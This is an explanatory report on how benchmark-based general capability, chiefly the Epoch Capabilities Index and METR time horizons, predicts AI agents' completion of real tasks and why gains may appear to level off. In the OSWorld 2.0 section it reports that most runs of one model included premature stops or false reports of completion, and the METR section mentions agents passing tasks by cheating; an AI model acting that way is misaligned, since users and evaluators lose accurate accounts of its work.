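# Whether AI Task Completion Rises with General Intelligence, and Where the Gains Level Off

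## What is being compared, and what "levelling off" can mean

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a language model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming and science too. Researchers can therefore estimate a single number for what a model's scores have in common. This number is the model's general capability, and it serves as a working stand-in for "general intelligence" in AI systems. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI.

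People who use AI systems want finished work, such as a fixed bug, a filed claim or an accurate forecast. More capable models generally finish more of it, but the link between capability and completion is loose, and there are several reasons it might weaken as models improve.

### Agents, harnesses and finished tasks

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, to complete a task in steps. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and runs its steps. Practitioners use these two words inconsistently, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as synonyms and describes any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together.

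Task completion means that the agent finishes a concrete task to the required standard, as shown by the state of the world afterwards. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say at the end of its run that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats a task or meets a slightly changed one, and how predictable and contained its failures are. A single success rate leaves out much of this. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, which is the relevant figure for a customer who expects the same service every time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%, which matters more to a programmer who can discard bad drafts.

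A model can know everything a task requires and still fail to complete it. One that can answer graduate-level science questions, for example, may fail to file a travel expense claim. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, an agent has to file a claim for a researcher who attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford. The agent has to read the reimbursement policy for the account codes, find the receipts in an inbox, check them against bank records and copy the employee number from an old report, the only place it appears. One receipt, for four nights' lodging, lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes, and the form needs the total, $2,353.99. A new email can change the claim halfway through. If the documents disagree, the agent should ask the user.

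The benchmark holds 108 workflows of this kind, which take a skilled human a median of about 1.6 hours. In the original tests of June 2026, the best configuration, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 20.6% of them. The same model scored 83.5% on a revised version of the first OSWorld, whose median task takes a human about two minutes. Agents usually failed because they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, or did not check the result, and rarely because they had trouble clicking or coding. Of 108 runs by the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7, 86 were labelled in the study as including a premature stop or a false report of completion.

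The harness also affected the completion rate. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks when it could make one tool call per step and 18.2% when it could make several.

Later figures are higher, though hard to compare. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard lists Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5.1, which completed 41.7% of tasks and had a partial score of 77.9%, on modified tasks with modified grading. A partial score gives credit for each intermediate check that the work passes. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is also a partial score, so it should not be compared with the 20.6%.

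### The logistic curve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link capability to test results with one equation, which is also the basis of the ECI:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A high α means the tasks in the test are of similar difficulty, so a small gain in capability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. When the difficulties are more spread out, α is lower and the score rises more slowly with capability.

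With α = 1, equal steps in capability give these results:

| C − D | Score | Gain in points | Failures per 100 tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 12% | | 88 |
| −1 | 27% | 15 | 73 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 | 50 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 27 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 2 |

Each one-unit increase in C − D multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by e, about 2.7. Moving C − D from −2 to 0 lifts success from 12% to 50%, but an equal move from 2 to 4 lifts it only from 88% to 98%. On a chart of scores over time, progress therefore seems to be ending during the second move, even though capability has grown at the same rate throughout.

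Usefulness has not necessarily levelled off either. The move from 2 to 4 cuts failures from 11.9 to 1.8 per hundred. If a clerk redoes every failed claim by hand, that removes most of the clerk's remaining work. The earlier move gains 38 points but still leaves the clerk with half the claims.

The gain can be larger still when a task consists of many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of finishing t steps without error is then p^t. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task the model can manage at that rate:

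H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, a step accuracy of 88% gives about 5 steps, and 98% gives about 34. This ten-point gain at the top of the curve adds about 29 steps, while the 38-point gain from 12% to 50% adds less than one.

Real agents violate both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. A constant accuracy of 99% would have kept the chance of an error-free run above one half for 68 turns, but for the best model in this trial, Qwen3-32B, it fell below one half within 15. Models became more likely to err when the preceding text contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps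 in a single turn. The formula helps explain why small gains can matter, but it poorly predicts how long a particular agent will work without error.

How success is measured also changes the shape of the curve. On *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit. They fully completed 13.0% and 20.6% of tasks, so Claude finished over 50% more. The leading models look close by partial credit, but an employer who can use only finished claims would see a wide gap.

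### Why capability has no natural unit

The table above raises capability one "unit" at a time, and what counts as a unit is partly a harmless convention. Ho and colleagues point out that predicted scores don't change if you add the same amount to every C and every D, or if you divide every C and D by a constant and multiply every α by that constant. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit size, which Epoch AI does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because equal differences on one scale remain equal on the other.

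The deeper problem is whether equal differences in the number are equal differences in capability at all. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that they are not, and that AI capability has "no good y-axis". A little algebra makes the point. Write S for e^C and T for e^D. With α = 1, the logistic equation becomes

score = S / (S + T)

and predicts exactly the same scores as before. But four models with C at 0, 1, 2 and 3 now have S at 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress that was steady on the first scale is exponential on the second. Had the second scale been the customary one, a switch to the first would have looked like a slowdown. No benchmark result can decide between them, because both fit every result equally well.

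In practice the choice of curve determines the answer, and the logistic is a convention. *General capability* adds that the method assumes the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the data determine only how the models rank. Epoch AI is more confident, holding that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, though it grants that other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

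Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture of ECI scores much the same. He worries more about the tests, because their builders choose tasks that separate current models. If new benchmarks become sensitive to ever smaller differences, an index built on them could keep rising steadily while the underlying improvement shrinks. The equation can correct for this only if the assumed shape of the curve is right.

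The choice of scale can greatly change how large an advance looks, as with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. *General capability* cites figures from the evaluation organisation METR that put the 50% horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one version change was a bigger advance than all of computing history up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was a little over one doubling in a long series of doublings. Few people would accept the first reading, which is why Lewis distrusts minutes as a direct measure of capability.

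Raw benchmark scores have the same weakness in a simpler form. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one did, its score rises by 20 percentage points, whether its mathematical ability has improved greatly or it has picked up one missing skill that 60 similar problems required.

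A claim that "progress is slowing" therefore needs a named scale before anyone can check it. Some scales, such as hours saved, money earned, games won or forecast error, have their own units. They measure narrower things than capability, but a doubling on them has a definite meaning. Lewis compares the present situation to early thermometry, when mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed and physicists had not yet worked out a theory of temperature. Physicists could at least calibrate against freezing and boiling points, while AI has few such references.

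### Four reasons for levelling off

Even on an agreed scale, a curve can flatten for quite different reasons.

A measurement ceiling is the point where a test can no longer measure improvement, because its items are solved, faulty or too few. The first OSWorld is close to this ceiling. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents had passed 85% on the revised version of OSWorld by July 2026, compared with a human baseline of 72.36%. It reports a best result of only 20.6% on the longer workflows of *OSWorld 2.0*. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also keep the top score below 100%, because correct answers to those items are marked wrong.

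A task ceiling is the best result that any system, however intelligent, could get on a task. For example, the best possible result against a perfect player of noughts and crosses is a draw. Chance can also impose a ceiling, since nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. The error that even the best possible forecaster would make with the available information is called the irreducible error.

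Other limits come from outside both the task and the system. Two inputs are complementary when more of one adds little without more of the other, and intelligence often needs complementary inputs such as laboratories, data, permissions or time. Even if an AI system designs a better drug in an afternoon, testing it in patients still takes time.

The fourth possibility is a bound on intelligence itself. If there is a best possible way of learning from a given body of experience, a system that already learns that way would gain nothing from a cleverer design. We cannot tell from the ECI whether such a bound exists. The index has no maximum, as Epoch AI notes, because its equation lets C rise without limit as the score approaches 100%.

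These explanations lead to different predictions. This report first establishes how far general capability predicts finished work, then uses the cases to test the explanations one by one. If the old test was the limit, a harder test of the same skill should separate models again, but it will not help where the best models already play perfectly. If progress is limited by scarce laboratory time, more laboratories should restart it with the same model. A system at the bound of intelligence could still gain from better information or faster hardware, but not from greater intelligence.

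## The Epoch Capabilities Index: how well one number predicts task success

Ho and colleagues described the method behind the ECI in a November 2025 paper that Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote. About ten of the 38 benchmarks they used test an agent on tasks in a terminal, a browser, a game or a code repository. Most of the others require a single answer.

### How the index is fitted

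Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the possible scores were missing. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions and took the other scores from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models.

Each model has one unknown, its capability C, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty D and its steepness α. Given any guess at these unknowns, the logistic curve yields a predicted score for every filled cell. The fitting program starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all steepnesses at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of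 0 and a steepness of 1 to fix the scale's zero and unit. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

The method depends on models that took several tests. Suppose one model scored 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard test, both with α = 1. Its capability is then 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2.2 units below the hard test's, so the hard test is 4.4 units harder. Now suppose a newer model took only the hard test and scored 50%. Its capability equals that test's difficulty, so its expected score on the easy test, which it never took, is about 99%.

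Ho and colleagues' main assumption is that one number per model is enough, which they grant is false but adopt for simplicity. Some of their other choices made little difference. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores as well as the logistic curve does, which supports Lewis's point that benchmark results cannot be used to choose between curves. When they refitted the index 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included.

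They also checked whether developers inflate the index by training for well-known tests. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on recent benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements than on recent ones they don't report. That gap equals between two and three months of progress at the frontier, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of a similar size.

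The index uses one average score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. It probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. The selection of benchmarks also leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Ho and colleagues use R², the share of variation in actual scores that a prediction accounts for, to measure how well the index reproduces those scores. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The mean R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than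 predicted and several Claude models did worse.

### The trend at the frontier

Among models that set a record on release, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65.

Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the record-setting models, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. With the same procedure, they also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so the result needed other evidence to support it. Epoch AI later estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 ECI points a year in April 2024. It found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons, which began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

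The faster pace has held since. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had advanced by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models two years earlier. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models that do not reason this way gained 6 points a year.

Differences in score between successive models are less certain than the index's overall slope. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval of 140.9 to 143.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out a little over three months later and scored 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so the higher score is not firm evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable.

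Developers have released several stronger models since Epoch's estimate. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That index has its own tests and scale, so the score doesn't show where the model falls on the ECI.

### How far benchmarks agree

In January 2026 Epoch AI checked whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another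 coding test does.

Some of this agreement exists only because newer models are better at everything. For example, suppose five generations of three models each take two tests, and every generation beats all earlier ones on both. Even if the two tests rank the three models within each generation in opposite orders, the rank correlation across all 15 models is still 0.93. That figure would mislead a customer choosing among the three newest models, because the best one on one test is the worst on the other.

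Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart rank in much the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so their rankings can differ more from those on other tests. The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but it is calculated from those same benchmarks. Even so, the lowest correlation is only 0.46.

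Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so a model that scores well for its date on one benchmark still tends to score well for its date on the others. However, the sample was only 19 models, and a straight line removes only steady improvement, so a sudden jump by a whole generation of models would still raise the correlations.

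### From the index to a time horizon

Agreement between benchmarks does not show that the index predicts which tasks an agent can finish. Ho and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing capability with METR's 50% time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models, kept the rest for checking, and arrived at this formula:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The paper does not state the unit of the formula's output, but one of its forecasts implies minutes. That forecast extends the trend by three years, to a capability of about 4.5, and gives a horizon of 17 weeks. For C = 4.5 the formula yields about 167,000, and 167,000 minutes is about 2,780 hours, or between 16 and 17 weeks of 168 hours each. The 17 weeks therefore include nights and weekends, and a person working 40 hours a week would need about 70 weeks for a task of that length.

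According to the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability (ln 2 divided by 3.69). This is roughly 5 points on the published index, which matches the rule of thumb Epoch AI gave when it launched the ECI. If the rule still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means that horizons double in a little under four and a half months.

The fit has an R² of 0.85, higher than for most single benchmarks. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, though with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. This is surprising because it is a coding test and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

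An R² of 0.85 still allows large errors for individual models, because it measures the fit to the logarithms of time horizons, which range from minutes to hours. If the models were spread evenly between Claude 2.0, for which the formula predicts about 2 minutes, and GPT-5, for which it predicts about 3 hours, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

The formula is more accurate for one of two models released about a month apart. OpenAI's o3 has a capability of 2.51, from which the formula predicts 108 minutes, close to the 121 minutes listed in METR's January 2026 table. Claude Opus 4 has a capability of 2.26, which gives 43 minutes, less than half the 101 minutes listed in the same table.

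The comparison is not exact, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to horizons that METR first published in 2025, while the January 2026 table uses a revised set of tasks. The new tasks may account for part of the error. But lengthening all horizons by the same factor would not change the ratio of o3's horizon to Claude Opus 4's, which is 2.5 according to the formula and 1.2 in METR's results. For the formula to give 101 minutes, Claude Opus 4 would need a capability of 2.49, almost the same as o3's, instead of its actual 2.26. That difference is about five months of progress at the frontier.

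The index therefore predicts horizons well across several years of models, but it is much less accurate for comparing two models released within a few months of each other, which is the choice customers usually face.

A model's estimate can also change when its own results have not, because all models and benchmarks are fitted together. A February 2026 forecast of horizons, based on an extended version of the index, first put Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because Claude scored high on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Google then published many scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Including them lowered the puzzles' estimated difficulty, and GPT-5.3 Codex came out slightly ahead.

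### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what a single number leaves out. It used principal component analysis, which combines benchmark scores into weighted sums called components. The first component has the weights that capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what is left.

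The first component accounted for about half of the variation. The most heavily weighted benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model scores high on this component by doing well across the benchmarks. The component is close to what the ECI measures.

The second component was much smaller. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agents: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33). Its largest negative weights were on VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), which test video and image understanding, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level suggests. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions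 of Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

The evidence for this component is weak. It was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which may hide some real differences between models.

The component does fit the error for Claude Opus 4, which has one of the five highest scores on it and whose horizon the index underestimated by more than half. A speculative comparison from mid-2025 gave a similar result. It plotted METR horizons against scores on Starburst, a test of how well models solve unfamiliar problems, and the newer Claude models had longer horizons than OpenAI models with similar scores. However, the chart included only a handful of models, and METR's longer tasks also require more specialised knowledge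 than its short ones. The pattern may not have lasted either. In the February 2026 forecast, which used eight later models, Anthropic's models had slightly shorter horizons than predicted and several of OpenAI's had longer ones.

Users sometimes report a gap of this kind between intelligence and usefulness. In late 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but worse than before on many forms of usefulness, and kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression, and a single capability score could not confirm or refute it.

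### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one component explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all the abilities at once.

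AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models, which learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

In a deep world, a model that improves at mathematics and science should also get better at filing the travel expense claim from *OSWorld 2.0*, even if its developer never trained it on office work. In a contingent world, it will get better at filing the claim only if someone pays for training on tasks of that kind. Capability could keep rising across the board in both worlds, but in the contingent one it would rise only while the money, data and computing power lasted.

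Benchmark scores would look much the same under the deep view and the contingent view, so more of them will not settle which is right. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which would make less sense if general ability were enough. But training in one industry might improve performance in others, which would make the spending consistent with the deep view too.

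Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data. If scores on these tasks still tracked general capability, that would support the deep view. This is hard to do because outsiders do not know what that data contains. There is also a selection effect, because tests on which leading models do badly attract the most attention.

Developers could run a more direct test by training copies of one model, each on a different skill, and then testing every copy on all the skills. In a deep world, every copy would improve on all of them, while in a contingent world each would improve mainly at the skill it had practised.

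A third possibility is that the common component mostly reflects size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines construct validity, or whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is often a stand-in for the number of parameters, a model's adjustable values. Larger models would then do better at both algebra and history even if the two subjects had little in common.

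Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, together with measurement error, determine the scores. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which also predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that extracts abilities from scores without allowing for measurement error.

Size alone cannot explain ECI scores, however. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if developers never increased the computing power used for training, because training methods improve. The estimate is rough, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

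### More than one axis

An August 2026 extension of the index rates each model on four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older kinds of question answering. It predicted scores held back from the fit much better than a single number did.

Part of that improvement probably comes from the human data. The extension treats groups of humans as additional test-takers, and humans do not fit a single scale made for AI models. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

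The four axes are also less certain than they look. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of axes until two assumptions were added: that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis. The single index gives stable estimates, but it hides the difference between a model that is good at agentic work and one that is good at science.

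### Whether the common factor weakens at the top

Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which psychologists have long debated, states that general intelligence explains less of the variation in test scores among the most able people than among the least able. If this also held for AI, the ECI would predict success on particular tasks less accurately as models improved.

In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernandez-Orallo looked for the effect in a 2015 competition in which programs played many different video games, and in an artificial environment with simple interactive programs. The law did not appear in either, and the data did not clearly support the reverse, a common factor that grows stronger with ability. These programs were very different from today's language models, so the result does not directly apply to them.

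Krakauer found that the first component explained less of the variation among newer language models. On four older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

The last figure comes from only four models. The tests may also explain much of the fall. Leading models were near the measurement ceiling on some of them. Differences between scores there are small and partly random, so the correlations would drop even if the underlying abilities were as closely linked as before. Giving harder tests to many models of the same age would show whether the common factor is really weakening.

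### Predicting agents' scores from cheaper tests

Researchers can use the link between general tests and agentic tasks to save money. Running one model through an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars and take days. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the result from 100 short questions instead.

The researchers drew the questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks with about 60,000 items. For each agentic benchmark, they picked items on which the models ranked in a similar order to their ranking on that benchmark, favouring some that also captured broad differences between models. They then used a regression to predict a model's benchmark score from its answers to those items. To test the method, they left out each of the 14 models in turn, chose the items and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

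| Agentic benchmark | Average error, percentage points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIA (research questions using the web) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (fixes with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The questions cost less than 1% as much as the full tests. The results are more impressive than similar correlations from older studies because all 14 models date from 2025 or early 2026, so the method could not succeed merely by separating old models from new ones.

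The predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error of the four benchmarks, about two points, but they ranked the models least accurately. This happens when the true scores are close together, because even a small error can then swap two models. A developer using the predictions to choose between two models would pick the wrong one about one time in five.

The selected items were often unrelated to the target task. Of the 100 chosen for SWE-bench Verified, 65 involved images and only 7 tested code generation. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguished between the models, while the visual puzzles still did. This fits the idea that both kinds of task draw on a common ability.

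It could also be partly luck. With 60,000 items and 13 models, some items will match the order of the models by chance. Testing on a model that was left out guards against this, but 14 models are still very few, and the result for SWE-bench Verified was fragile. Song and colleagues normally resample the target tasks many times so that the regression does not rely too heavily on one set of scores. Without resampling, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39.

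All the agentic scores came from the same harness, OpenHands, so the study does not show whether the predictions would hold for products that run the same models in other software. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model is built or trained very differently from the models used to choose the questions, and they recommend updating that set of models regularly.

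## METR's time horizons: long tasks at 50% and 80% success

The ECI ranks models, but a score of 150 is little help to a manager deciding what to delegate. METR, a research nonprofit, instead measures models in human working time. It publishes both a 50% time horizon and an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

### From human times to a curve

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and related work. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. A program scores every result.

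To set the length of each task, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's figure instead.

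Next, METR uses a small separate set of tasks to choose a harness for the model, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are estimated for each model. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by b. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 0.8.

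Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of about 293 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 on 49-minute tasks to even on 293-minute tasks, which are about 2.6 doublings longer. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.58, and the fitted curve predicts a success rate of about 36% on a ten-hour task. METR reads the horizons off this curve, so the suite need not contain a task of exactly 293 minutes.

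The result depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. When METR expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also changed the software it used to run the tests, but this explained only a small part of the difference.

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, so solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A developer could try to achieve this by training on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems.

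The horizon estimates also depend on the fitting procedure. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that discourages extreme values in the fit. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The estimate also assumes a person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. A professional who already knows the code might need much less time, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long the same work takes in an ordinary job.

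METR also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of further differences, which says that the tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize a single mistake. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This is a fair objection to treating the horizon as the length of job an employer can hand to an AI, but a weaker objection to using horizons to compare models, since every model is tested on the same tasks.

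Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. By that estimate, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about three to eight minutes in visual computer use.

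A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

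Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, whereas a curve based on human time alone predicts about 60% if runs are independent. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do, which human time only partly predicts. An employer who learns which tasks an agent always completes can delegate those with more confidence than the 50% figure suggests, but retrying is unlikely to help with the tasks it always fails.

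### Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons

The following values come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 6.0 |
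| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

The choice of success rate can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, almost twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80% horizon. The intervals overlap so much that neither difference is reliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the same 12-hour figure, taken from METR's page in April, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

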